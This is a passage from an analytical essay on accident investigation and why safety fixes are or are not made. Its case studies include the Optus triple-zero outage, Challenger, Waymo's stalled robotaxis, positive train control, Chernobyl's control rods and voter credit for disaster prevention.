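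Woods and Cook start from *local rationality*, the idea that people's actions are usually reasonable given what they know, what they are attending to and the conflicting goals they are trying to balance. So an investigator should reconstruct the situation as the people in it saw it, and ask why the action made sense to them. Sidney Dekker's field guide for investigators devotes a chapter to this reconstruction. Dekker recommends treating human error as a symptom of trouble deeper inside the system rather than as the cause of a mishap.

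The best argument for this approach is that it finds fixes people would otherwise miss. Woods and Cook describe investigations of military air crashes that had concluded by 1947 that pilot error was the cause, because the aircraft could fly, other pilots flew them safely, and the instruments had shown the necessary information. Fitts and Jones then studied how pilots used their cockpits. They found that pilots quite often misread an instrument or worked the wrong control, especially when busy, and that the cockpit layout made particular mistakes likely. Usually the pilots caught the mistake, or nothing else was wrong at the time, so there was no crash. The remedy was to redesign the displays and controls, which an investigator who had stopped at pilot error would have had no reason to consider.

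The same question makes the Optus outage look different. In the six earlier upgrades of this type of firewall, the latest two weeks before, the engineers had not isolated the equipment, so there had been no traffic to divert. This time the network engineer had doubts about the procedure and isolated the firewall to be cautious. Because the step that cut off the emergency calls was a precaution, it is hard to blame the outage on a lack of care.

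Schott also found it "astounding" that engineers could overlook alerts because upgrade work was going on. Perhaps it was, but equipment under repair often sets off alerts, and it would help to know how many alerts during the previous fifteen upgrades were false alarms. Surfing Complexity criticises the review mainly for a lack of curiosity. Hochstein complains that Schott did not ask why the firewall was classified as low risk, though whoever classified it presumably had a reason.

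Hochstein is less convincing in claiming that none of the ten mistakes involved a failure to follow process. The first mistake listed is that some engineers skipped the meetings meant to assess the work's impact. Hochstein also concedes that Schott may not have had access to the people who knew the answers.

Local rationality also has a weakness, because nearly everything people do makes sense to them at the time. For example, an engineer might skip a check because it's late and the check has never found anything. Asking why an action made sense can therefore explain it without showing that it was acceptable, which someone has to judge separately.

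Investigators also need people to tell them frankly how the work really gets done. When Optus released the review, its chairman, John Arthur, said the company would impose financial penalties and "termination in appropriate cases", Information Age reported. Staff who expect such punishment have good reason to keep quiet about their usual shortcuts.

Schott did later describe one reason why people might not have followed the rules. In *Minister, when it comes to calling triple zero*, the opposition senator Sarah Henderson recounts a Senate hearing at which Schott spoke of a "culture of carelessness" at Optus and criticised a 40-page risk management document as too convoluted for anyone to implement. If staff could not follow the document, telling them to take more care will not help.

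### The dispute over root causes

A *root cause* is the single underlying cause to which an investigation attributes a failure. Root cause analysis is a family of methods for finding it, and the simplest is to keep asking "why?" until the answer seems basic enough.

Cook thought the idea of a root cause was wrong for complex systems, because their accidents need several faults to combine. If an accident needed three faults, nothing about the accident makes one of them the root. Anyone who picks one must be using some other test, such as which fault came first, which is cheapest to fix, or who was responsible for it. Cook suspected that the motive was usually a social need to blame something specific.

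*Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods* (Hollnagel and Speziali, 2008), written for Sweden's nuclear inspectorate, surveyed the available methods because more and more accidents seemed impossible to explain by a simple chain of causes or by "human error".

There is still a good case for the method, because it gets people to act and this seems to do some good. *Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation*, a review of 11 studies of hospital investigations, describes one in which local managers rated 277 actions that staff had carried out. The managers said that 47.4% had made things "much better" and 37.0% "better", and that none had made things worse. These ratings are probably too favourable, since the managers were judging changes in their own organisations and rated only those that had been carried out. None of the 11 studies had comprehensive data on whether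 incidents happened again, and one reported that similar incidents did, despite several investigations.

Root cause analysis also suits simple faults that keep happening. If a factory machine jams every few days, an engineer can guess the cause, remove it, and see within a month whether the jams stop. Nobody can run that test on a one-off accident. The measurement fault at Canva was simple enough for the method, but the outage as a whole wasn't.

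The last argument is that the public is owed findings. *Optus faces $250m Triple Zero lawsuit* (Information Age, 2026) reports that Australia's telecommunications regulator took Optus to court in July 2026, alleging 1,005 breaches of its emergency-call obligations, each with a maximum penalty of A$250,000. A court can't fine a combination of conditions, but it only has to decide whether Optus had a duty and failed in it, not whether that failure was the root cause of anything. Accountability is therefore a reason to make findings about duties, but only a weak reason to look for a single cause.

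The dispute is also narrower in practice than it sounds, because people who do root cause analysis often list several causes. Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues examined 300 investigations by Australian health services in *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (2025), and 39% of these used some form of root cause analysis. The investigators named 3.1 contributing factors on average, though 23% of the investigations named none. Cook's argument against a single cause does not apply when investigators list several. The important questions are then which factors they list and what they recommend doing about them.

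### What investigations recommend

Bowditch and colleagues studied 300 investigations from 2022 and 2023 into the most serious category of harm in New South Wales, Victoria and Queensland. Nearly half of the factors they classified concerned the people involved rather than their equipment, tasks or organisation. They then graded about 1,300 recommendations by how much each relied on people changing what they do, using a scale adapted from the US Department of Veterans Affairs.

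| Grade | Share | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 6% | Relies less on people's actions, often by changing equipment | Alter the electronic record so that only a doctor of registrar level or above can authorise changes to the criteria for an emergency call |
| Medium | 51% | Changes policies, guidelines or practices | Review ward safety meetings so that staff have more chance to spot risks |
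| Weak | 43% | Relies on people behaving differently | Share the lessons with the relevant department |

A larger review found nearly the same share of strong recommendations. Fewer than 7% of its 4,579 recommendations were system-focused, effective or strong, according to *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients*, a study of health staff's views that cites the review.

A better theory of accidents does not seem to be enough to change this. NHS England has replaced root cause analysis with an approach that looks at the whole system of work. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* (Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) compares seven reports written before the change at one large mental health trust with seven written after it. The average score, on eight questions each marked from 0 to 2, rose from 1.09 to 1.73. The newer reports scored higher on considering local rationality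 (1.86 against 1.42) and on avoiding counterfactuals (1.57 against 1.0), but with so few reports neither difference was statistically significant.

The newer reports contained more fixes than the older ones, 135 compared with 57, but the fixes were hardly better. In both sets, most were administrative, the least effective category on the scale that Challinor and colleagues used. Reminders to follow an existing policy or standard made up 16% of the fixes in the older reports and 19% in the newer ones. Checks on whether staff were complying rose from 4% to 11%. The older reports contained two changes to the physical environment, and the newer ones had none.

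So what investigators recommend probably depends on more than how they think about causes. They may not think of strong fixes, or they may lack the authority to order them. When Lea and colleagues gave people a list of eight fixes, two of them strong, 29% of the fixes people chose were strong, though they didn't have to pay for any of them.

The grades are also uncertain, because they are predictions based on the type of fix. Bowditch and colleagues did not test whether the strong fixes had prevented more harm. Shortening the Optus timer, for example, would probably have earned a strong grade because it changed the network itself and did not require anyone to remember anything. The change was meant to help people reach 000, but it seems to have contributed to an outage in which they couldn't.

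Schott's 21 recommendations were better than her diagnosis might suggest. They included moving the company's operations centre to Australia and holding regular incident response exercises, according to Information Age's *Another Optus mobile outage blocks 46 Triple Zero calls* (2026). Despite his objections to her report, Hochstein praised its suggestion that Optus might treat Nokia more as a partner in complex matters. He also praised its advice to keep a small, trained team that can adapt as an emergency unfolds, rather than a long document of instructions for every scenario.

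Another Optus mobile outage in September 2026 blocked 46 emergency calls. It lasted about 76 minutes, compared with almost 14 hours for the outage the year before, and Optus said its monitoring identified the problem within minutes. The changes made since the earlier outage may have helped, or this fault may have been easier to spot because it also stopped ordinary calls.

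## Why many fixes would have prevented any given failure

Investigations tend to produce several fixes because removing any one necessary condition from an accident path stops the accident. An accident that needed *k* conditions together therefore had at least *k* possible fixes.

For example, a fire at a San Francisco substation cut off power to about 130,000 customers on 20 December 2025. PG&E, the utility that owns the substation, hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate, and KTVU's *PG&E*, a local television report, summarises the findings. The building's open-air design and a particular weather pattern made the air inside very humid, and the humidity and cold caused water to condense on the back of an insulating board. Moisture, contamination and contact between the board and the arm of a circuit breaker then let electricity flow where it shouldn't, and the resulting flash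 started the fire. PG&E could have weatherproofed the building, cleaned the equipment or kept the board away from the arm. The building had been open since the 1940s and the equipment design dated from 2010, so the substation had run for about fifteen years with some of these conditions in place.

The list can be longer than *k*, because people can also add new defences. In February 2024 an AT&T employee caused a major outage by adding a misconfigured piece of equipment to the company's American mobile network during routine night maintenance. Surfing Complexity quotes the eight factors that the Federal Communications Commission, the American regulator, blamed. One was the configuration error. Most of the others were missing or weak defences, such as a lack of peer review, too little testing and poor controls on changes to the core of the network. An investigator can always think of another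 defence that would have helped.

### A system with thirty flaws

Suppose a system has 30 latent flaws and any three of them together can cause an accident. There are 4,060 ways to choose three flaws from 30. Suppose each combination is equally likely to cause the next accident.

After an accident, investigators know which three flaws were involved, and fixing any one of them would certainly have prevented it. Beforehand, nobody knows which three of the 30 flaws will combine. Each flaw belongs to 406 of the 4,060 possible combinations, because it can join with any two of the other 29. Fixing one flaw in advance therefore removes only 10% of the risk.

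Further repairs help, but each removes fewer combinations than the one before:

| Flaws fixed | Combinations left | Risk left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,060 | 100% |
| 1 | 3,654 | 90% |
| 5 | 2,300 | 57% |
| 10 | 1,140 | 28% |
| 20 | 120 | 3% |

Fixing five flaws at random still leaves 57% of the risk. That is quite a good result for five repairs, but the team will probably get little credit for it. Fixed flaws can no longer cause accidents, so the next accident will result entirely from flaws that nobody fixed. Investigators will find three such flaws, each perhaps cheap to repair, and will have no reason to mention the five repairs the team made.

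The same will happen to a team that fixed 20 flaws and removed 97% of the risk. Its next accident will also involve three unfixed flaws, and the report on it could look just like a report on a team that had fixed nothing. This is a selection effect. Accidents involve only unfixed flaws, so anyone who reads only accident reports sees only the omissions. The benefit of the fixes would show up in the accident rate. If the system with 30 flaws had one accident a year on average, the system with ten would have one about every 34 years.

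The model is too simple because it assumes that every accident takes exactly three flaws, that people know about all 30 flaws, that every repair works, and that no repair creates a new flaw. The last assumption matters most, and it is wrong. The reasoning also works for other numbers. If an accident needs *k* flaws out of *n*, fixing one at random removes *k*/*n* of the risk, so fixing one of 300 flaws removes 1% of the risk when accidents take three.

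In a real system, most combinations are also harmless. If only one in a hundred of the 4,060 could cause an accident, about 41 would be dangerous. Fixing a random flaw would still remove 10% of the risk on average. But one flaw might belong to a single dangerous combination and another to eight, and fixing the flaw that belongs to eight would remove about 20%.

The conclusion changes more when some flaws matter much more than others. If each combination containing one particular flaw is ten times as likely to occur as each combination without it, that flaw will play a part in about 53% of accidents, compared with under 9% for each of the other flaws. Leaving it unfixed could well be a mistake if people could tell which flaw it was. The fault in Canva's gateway may have been such a flaw, since every request had to pass through the gateway.

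Saying that a cheap fix for one flaw would have prevented an accident is a weak criticism, because the same is true of every flaw involved. A fair critic has to find evidence, available at the time, that this flaw deserved more attention than the others.

### Warnings that came to nothing

After a disaster, reviewers nearly always find warnings that people ignored, and these are the signs critics usually point to. Ignoring a warning is easier to excuse than it looks, because the people who received it also received others like it, most of which came to nothing.

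The classic study of this is Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962). Wohlstetter, an American historian of military intelligence, asked how Japan could surprise the American fleet in Hawaii in December 1941, when American intelligence could read secret Japanese codes and usually predicted Japan's diplomatic moves. She concluded that the useful signals had arrived among many others that pointed elsewhere. The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight*, on the attacks of 11 September 2001, quotes her remark that it is "much easier after the event to sort the relevant from the irrelevant signals". It adds that hindsight makes the path events took so clear that everything else becomes harder to see.

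Suppose an agency gets 200 warnings a year that look equally serious, and one of them is true. Acting on any one warning costs $100,000. After the disaster, a reviewer will find the true warning and conclude that the agency could have prevented it for $100,000. But the agency couldn't have known beforehand which warning was true, so it would have had to act on all 200, at a cost of $20 million.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, applied this argument to the space shuttle *Challenger* in his 2007 essay *Hindsight bias*. There had been warnings about the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the shuttle. Yudkowsky argued that to prevent the disaster, NASA would have had to attend to every warning that seemed equally severe, which would have cost much more than fixing the seals.

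One of Yudkowsky's readers objected that the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission investigating the accident, had tried to describe a general policy for all problems of that level. Another objected to a similar remark of Yudkowsky's about the 2001 attacks, saying that the people in charge of preventing terrorism had been worried about something very like what happened. Yudkowsky asked which other fifty things they had been worried about. That is the right question to ask about any ignored warning, and we can partly answer it for *Challenger* because the record is unusually good.

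### The night before the *Challenger* launch

*Challenger* broke up soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The cause was a leak of hot gas through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Each joint had two rubber O-rings to keep the gas in. Rubber hardens in the cold, and a hard ring is slower to fill a gap.

On the afternoon before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned that the temperature at launch would be about 26°F (-3°C). That evening they held a conference call with NASA, which the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later reconstructed. Thiokol recommended in writing that NASA not launch with the O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C), the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. On that flight, a year before, hot gas had got past the first ring in some joints and blackened the grease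 behind it.

NASA's managers objected. George Hardy, at the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, said he was appalled but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, said that NASA had flown 24 times without a temperature limit for the joints and that a 53-degree rule might prevent any launch until April. Thiokol's people then left the call for half an hour. A senior vice president asked the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company rejoined the call and recommended launching.

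The managers had some grounds for doubt. When they asked the engineer Roger Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. Gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F, so cold was not the only cause. But Thiokol had tested how well the rings kept contact with metal moving away from them, as happened when a joint opened slightly at ignition. At 100°F the ring kept contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes.

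Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to show NASA that it was ready to fly. That night, he said, the company somehow ended up trying to prove that the motor would not work, and it couldn't do that either.

People had other worries about the launch. NASA had already delayed it by a day because of crosswinds. After the call, Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, raised two more problems, ice on the launch pad and bad weather where ships were to recover the boosters. The next morning Rockwell, the main contractor for the shuttle's orbiter, told NASA that it could not assure it that flying was safe, because nobody knew where the ice would go when the engines fired. NASA launched anyway, and the commission found that the ice had not caused the accident. The ice was therefore the kind of warning Yudkowsky had in mind, one that looked serious but did not lead to disaster.

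But following Thiokol's advice would have required nothing extra of NASA, because waiting for warmer weather would have dealt with the ice and the O-rings together, and perhaps with the recovery area too. Three days before the launch, forecasters had expected temperatures in the mid-sixties, so waiting a few days would probably have been enough. Mulloy was objecting to the burden of a permanent rule. Thiokol's advice did amount to such a rule, but NASA could have waited that week and argued about it afterwards.

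Yudkowsky's argument is stronger for the years before the launch. Redesigning the joint would have been expensive, and NASA also had to deal with the shuttle's other problems. But the commission found written objections going back to 1977, when a test showed that the joint opened under pressure, although Thiokol's analysis had predicted it would close. A NASA engineer called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable", and a memorandum a few months later warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". In July 1985 Boisjoly wrote to Lund that NASA risked losing a flight without a dedicated team on the problem. That same month Mulloy placed a formal constraint on launches, which he waived six times in a row before *Challenger*.

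The sociologist Diane Vaughan read this record differently. She had studied corporate misconduct, and early press coverage led her to expect it here too, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. But in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) she concluded that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules. Each time a booster came back with a damaged ring, engineers and managers analysed the damage, decided it was acceptable and flew again, until damage that nobody had expected seemed normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Thiokol took part in it, telling NASA in February 1985 that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable".

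Vaughan's account explains the decision better than it defends it. The long habit of accepting damage explains why Mulloy expected to hear that the joint was safe enough to fly. But that night the company that had always told him it was safe enough was telling him the opposite, and he should have given this more weight because it was a change.

### Telling negligence from bad luck

Pearl Harbor and *Challenger* suggest three things to check before calling a failure negligent: what people had written down beforehand, how much the warning stood out from others at the time, and what people would have had to give up to act on it.

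Hindsight can't influence what was written before a failure, but it can influence which documents people quote afterwards. A warning stands out if it names the part that will fail and the conditions in which it will fail, or if it comes from somebody who rarely objects. Thiokol's recommendation had all of these features. Rockwell's warning about the ice was vaguer, and the commission found it hard to conclude that Rockwell had advised against launching.

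The cost should include acting on every warning that looked equally strong. If *N* warnings look alike and one is true, each has a 1 in *N* chance of being true. Under the negligence standard that Kamin and Rachlinski's jurors had to apply, people should act on them only if the harm is more than *N* times the cost of one precaution. In the example of 200 warnings, ignoring them would be negligent if the disaster did more than $20 million of harm. A warning that stands out makes *N* smaller, so the second check affects the third.

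The *Challenger* launch does badly on all three. Canva's delay with its gateway patch does much better, because nothing had distinguished that patch from the others in the queue.

The answer can also differ between people in the same organisation. Jesse Moore and Arnold Aldrich, the senior NASA managers who approved the launch, had not heard of Thiokol's recommendation, so it would be unfair to say they ignored it. In their case, the failure was in how NASA passed on bad news.

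These checks have a serious weakness, because an organisation where nobody dares to write down a worry would look blameless. Reviewers also search the archives for the memo whose warning came true. They can correct for this by reading everything filed as urgent in the same months, to see how many other alarming memos there were and what became of them. If a dangerous business had no such memos, that would itself be suspicious.

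### Why not make every fix?

Even rich organisations may have to choose between fixes. In the model, an accident takes three flaws, so a rich company could prevent accidents by fixing 28 of the 30, but only if repairs never create new flaws.

Adding one flaw to a system with 30 creates 435 new three-flaw combinations, while fixing one of the 30 removes 406. A fix that removes one flaw and adds another therefore leaves the risk unchanged, and a fix that removes one and adds two raises it by about 11%. Fixes can also interfere with each other. Thirty fixes form 435 pairs, and testing each fix alone will not show which pairs interfere.

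Cook argues that changes meant to eliminate small, frequent failures, especially new technology, can make large, rare ones possible. These take so long to appear that the system may have changed several more times by then, which makes it hard to tell which change was responsible. He also thinks that remedies adopted after an accident usually make a system more complicated and tie its parts more closely together. They bring little benefit, because the flaws keep changing and an identical accident was already very unlikely.

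Cook's (1999) poster *A brief look at the New Look in complex system failure* shows a cycle in which each round of remedies makes the system more brittle until, after a quiet period, it fails in a new way.

The sociologist Charles Perrow had already made a more pessimistic argument in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He thought serious accidents were inevitable in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts of the system affect one another in ways its operators can't foresee or quickly understand. Tight coupling means that events follow one another too quickly for people to step in. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they come from the way the system is built, even if they are rare. An extra safety device can make things worse because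 it adds parts and connections.

Safety fixes can't in general cause more harm than they prevent, because commercial flying has become far safer over decades in which airlines, manufacturers and regulators kept adding them. But each fix needs to prevent more harm than it causes, and engineers sometimes adopt one that they know causes damage.

NASA and Thiokol did this with the shuttle's boosters. Technicians checked the O-rings in each joint for leaks by blowing in air through a port. Putty protected the rings from the burning fuel, but it could also hide a ring that wasn't sealing, so the engineers raised the air pressure to blow through it. That left holes in the putty, and at launch jets of hot gas came through the holes and burned the rings. In the joint at the rocket's nozzle, according to the commission, the share of flights with ring damage or leaks rose from 12% to 56% after the first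 pressure increase, and to 88% after the second. These percentages come from a small number of flights, and a different joint failed on *Challenger*. Both organisations knew about the side effect and accepted it because they judged a ring that had never sealed to be a worse danger. They may have been right, but the leak test had become a main cause of damage to the rings.

### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

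The substation fire of December 2025 exposed a similar problem in a newer system. Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco treat a junction as a four-way stop when its traffic light has no power, as human drivers should. But a car sometimes sends a request for a "confirmation check" to one of the company's remote assistants and waits for an answer before it goes.

Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it had set up these checks out of caution when it first put cars on the road, and that they had worked well in smaller power cuts. This time the power went out across nearly a third of the city. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests that a backlog built up, and some cars sat in the road waiting for an answer.

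Just over 800 Waymo cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., a spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco. The company has about 70 remote assistants. Even if all 70 had been on duty and looking after only San Francisco, each would have had more than eleven cars. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that Waymo's data showed 1,593 stoppages of two minutes or more. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, people had to retrieve at least 63 of the cars by hand. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters going to two fires, including the substation fire.

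When a single car reaches a dark junction, asking a person is sensible and probably makes the crossing safer. But hundreds of cars now depended on the same few people, and a power cut made the cars ask at the same time. Hochstein, on Surfing Complexity, calls this a classic case of saturation, in which a system gets more work than it can handle. He notes that a company can rent more computers at short notice but can't add trained people that way. The problem is easy to miss in advance because it appears only under unusual load, and the checks had passed every smaller test.

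Like any accident, this one had several possible fixes. Waymo could have employed more assistants, taken its cars off the road sooner, given the city a direct line to someone in charge, or let the cars decide for themselves. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software, which suggests the first three fixes. Waymo did retrain its hotline staff and change how it ranks urgent problems, but it also changed the software so that, in a widespread power cut, it can send instructions to the whole fleet that let cars cross dark junctions without checking with a person.

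This should prevent the same backlog. But it also removes the human check during a large power cut, when the streets are most chaotic, and any error in the instruction will affect every car at once. KQED reported that a city supervisor had asked for an explanation of another traffic breakdown on 4 July 2026, though this may have had nothing to do with the checks. Waymo presumably weighed the risks of the new arrangement, as it must have done with the old one, but the old one ran for years before a power cut was big enough to expose its flaw.

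## How budgets and past failures decide which fixes are made

A cheap, safe and well-understood fix can still go unmade for decades, because somebody has to choose it over everything else the same people and money could be used for.

In software companies, the wait for a fix usually starts in a meeting. An article in ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, describes a typical one, held a few days after an outage and lasting an hour. Towards the end, somebody asks how the company will make sure this never happens again, people suggest fixes, and someone records them. The fixes may then become tickets in a tracking system. Engineers finish some of them in the next few weeks and set the rest aside to work on a promised feature or deal with the next outage.

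In a survey reported in the article, 91% of respondents thought the core purpose of these meetings was to collect and record fixes. Recording a fix is easier than making it, and the person who suggests one often doesn't have to pay for it or put other work aside. The most common kind of incident report exists partly to show that the company "did something", whether or not anyone finished the fixes.

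Skipping a fix can also be a good decision. At one company in the article, teams may reject a fix and accept a few small outages if they can repair them quickly and have more important work to do.

A fix has a better chance of being funded when people think the failure it addresses is likely, very harmful, and cheap to prevent. A failure makes people think another one is more likely and greatly increases the number of people demanding action, but it seldom makes the fix cheaper.

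### Fifty years of waiting for automatic brakes

Positive train control automatically stops a train if the driver misses a red signal, and slows it down if it is going too fast. It uses satellite positioning, trackside radio towers and a computer on the train.

The American case for automatic train control began in August 1969, when two commuter trains collided head-on near Darien, Connecticut. Four people died and 43 were hurt, according to *Testimony on Amtrak* (2019) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB first called for automatic train control in 1970, according to the trade magazine Progressive Railroading. But the NTSB can only make recommendations, and a separate agency, the Federal Railroad Administration, makes the rules for railways.

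The Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. finally has a system to prevent deadly rail accidents* (2021) reports that in the 1970s the railways were close to collapse, and nobody was going to make them buy a system costing billions. By the 1990s their finances had improved, and people argued about whether the system was worth its price. The Railroad Administration estimated that it would save about seven lives a year. Because federal rules require the benefits of a new regulation to outweigh its costs, the agency concluded that it could not order the railways to install the system. Government economists also warned that higher fares might push commuters into cars, causing more deaths on the roads than the system would prevent on the railways.

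The economists had a reasonable case, as a rough calculation shows. The NTSB investigated 154 accidents between 1969 and 2019 that it thinks the system would have prevented. They killed 305 people and injured 6,883, according to the Belfer Center's *The result of 50 years of NTSB investigations and advocacy*. The government values a life at just under $10 million, so the deaths come to about $3 billion. The railways put the cost of the system at about $14 billion. The injuries would have to be worth about $1.6 million each on average, or a sixth of a life, to make up the difference. Preventing damage to trains would narrow the gap, but the calculation already favors the system by counting fifty years of accidents against the cost of building it once.

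In the late 1990s the NTSB nearly dropped train control from its list of most-wanted improvements because its prospects looked so poor. A fix can therefore lose priority just because it has waited a long time. An official, Robert Lauby, argued successfully for keeping it. Grady Cothen, then a senior safety officer at the Railroad Administration, later said that he and his colleagues had expected the railways to install it only after "a very serious accident in a major metropolitan area".

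That accident happened on 12 September 2008 at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles. The driver of a Metrolink commuter train was texting, ran a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The House of Representatives had already passed a bill requiring train control, but opposition from the railways had kept it from passing the Senate. It became law just over a month after the collision, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Off track on safer trains* (2013), and gave the railways until the end of 2015 to comply.

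The technology and its price had not changed that month, and the crash barely affected estimates of the danger. Cass Sunstein, who oversaw regulation under President Obama, criticised the law for requiring a system that could not pass a cost-benefit test.

Even after the fix became a priority, the work was slow. Writing the detailed rules took four years, including a court challenge. One railway, BNSF, had to build about 6,000 radio towers and put computers on 5,000 locomotives, and each company's equipment had to work on the others' tracks. Most railways also lobbied for more time. In May 2015 an Amtrak train derailed in Philadelphia after entering a 50 mph curve at 106 mph, killing eight people. Amtrak had already installed the system on the southbound side and was a few weeks from installing it on the northbound side, where the train was. Congress still gave the railways another five years.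 They finished at the end of 2020, twelve years after Chatsworth and 51 years after Darien.

Opponents had said the money would do more good at level crossings, where roads cross the tracks, because these are the most common site of fatal rail accidents. Sarah Feinberg, who took over the Railroad Administration in 2015, replied that the industry would never have spent it that way. This is a good answer to the railways, because a fix should be compared with what would otherwise have been done with the money. It is a weaker defence of Congress, which could have ordered work on crossings instead. Congress chose the fix for collisions between trains because Chatsworth was one.

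It is still unclear how much the railways got back from the system. A BNSF executive told the Los Angeles Times that it had given the company building blocks for automating its trains. A commentator in Railway Age (2020) thought the railways had cancelled out the business benefits by also keeping their old control systems running. In 2023 the NTSB reported that the new system needed improvement to better prevent collisions (Funk, 2023).

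### The control rods at Chernobyl

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 was an RBMK, a Soviet design that used graphite to sustain the chain reaction and water to cool the fuel. Operators slowed the reaction by lowering control rods, which absorb neutrons, into the core. Most rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part. When an operator raised a rod all the way, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with water below it. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so when the rod started down again, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the channel and the reaction there sped up for a few seconds. Under some conditions, the emergency shutdown could therefore raise the reactor's power before reducing it.

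According to a popular account, Soviet officials knew about this flaw and left it alone because correcting it cost too much. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), written by its safety advisers and published with the reports of two Soviet inquiries, confirms that they knew. Engineers saw the effect in late 1983 while starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania, and also that winter at Chernobyl's fourth reactor, which later exploded. According to Forgotten Chernobyl, an enthusiasts' website, Ignalina's operators described it in a February 1984 letter to Moscow and several other plants, including Chernobyl.

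The chief design engineer for this type of reactor told the plants that he would limit how many rods operators could raise fully. He never did, and "apparently the matter was forgotten", the IAEA's advisers write. They say there seems to have been a widespread view that the dangerous conditions would never occur, and they don't give cost as the explanation. Almost all of those conditions occurred on the night of the accident.

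One of the Soviet inquiries, by a commission reporting to the nuclear regulator in 1991, listed other weaknesses that engineers had recognised beforehand:

| Weakness | Before the accident | After the accident |
|---|---|---|
| The rods took 18 seconds to go in fully | In 1976 the Kurchatov Institute, the design's scientific manager, called for an additional, faster shutdown system, and nobody built it | The rods take 12 seconds, and a separate system acts within 2.5 seconds |
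| A fully raised rod could speed up the reaction on its way down | After the 1983 tests, engineers proposed redesigning the rods and limiting how many could be fully raised, and neither happened | Operators must keep nearly all rods at least 1.2 metres inside the core, and plants have fitted redesigned rods |
| Steam in the cooling water could speed up the reaction | From 1976 the designers moved to slightly richer fuel, which did not solve the problem | Plants have added 80 to 90 fixed absorbers to each core and use richer fuel still |

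Soviet authorities announced the main changes less than six weeks after the Chernobyl accident. They could move quickly because engineers had already worked out much of what to do. Keeping the control rods partly inside the core only required resetting the switches that stopped them at the top.

Cost did matter at an earlier stage, since the commission traced the trouble with steam to the designers' wish to get as much energy as possible out of the fuel. But for the rods the problem was the estimate of probability. If the probability of an accident is put at zero, the expected loss is also zero, however terrible the accident would be, and even a nearly free fix looks like a waste of effort. On the railways, by contrast, everyone roughly agreed on how many people the missing brakes were killing, and the number was too small to justify the price.

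The commission was looking for ignored warnings, and by 1991 it knew which ones to look for. Still, these warnings pass the checks that Thiokol's passed on the night before *Challenger*, since engineers had written down which part would misbehave and in what conditions. It is less certain that correcting the rods would have saved the reactor. The IAEA's advisers call the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor", but say that a failed pump or a burst fuel channel could have set off an almost identical accident. The limit the chief design engineer had in mind was also poor. It would have let operators fully raise up to 150 rods, which the commission thought still allowed dangerous arrangements.

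### Who gets credit for prevention

If a fix works, the failure it was meant to prevent doesn't happen, and the people who paid for it have little to show. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, measured how much this hurts politicians in elections by comparing federal spending on natural disasters in each American county with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, from preparedness, such as flood control.

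Between 1985 and 2004 the US government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief, about sixteen times the $195 million it spent on preparedness. Voters seem to have encouraged this imbalance. Healy and Malhotra estimate that when relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote.

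Yet preparedness seems to have been the better investment. They estimate that each dollar prevented about $7 of damage within one presidential term and about $15 in total. The total could plausibly be anywhere from about $3 to $27, but even $3 would be a good return. These are averages over the projects the government paid for. If it chose the best projects first, the next ones would have returned less.

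Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals. Voters gave no credit for relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris, which anybody in the county could see. Voters may therefore ignore prevention because they prefer to receive money themselves. Healy and Malhotra also suggest that voters may ignore it because nobody can see a flood that didn't happen, but that explanation fits their findings less well.

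Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, doubt that voters undervalue prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, while 20% wanted the opposite. Respondents also rewarded a hypothetical governor more for a record of spending on prevention than for a record of spending on relief. Survey answers about a hypothetical governor may not reflect how people vote, but Gilens and colleagues also found that real ballot measures on disaster prevention were as likely to pass as other measures.

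The two studies are compatible if voters value prevention when they know about it but usually don't know. Survey respondents learn from the survey what the governor did about floods. In an ordinary election, a politician would have to tell them, and Gilens and colleagues cite research finding that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. If so, voters don't hear about prevention partly because the politicians who fund it don't think it is worth advertising.

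### The village well

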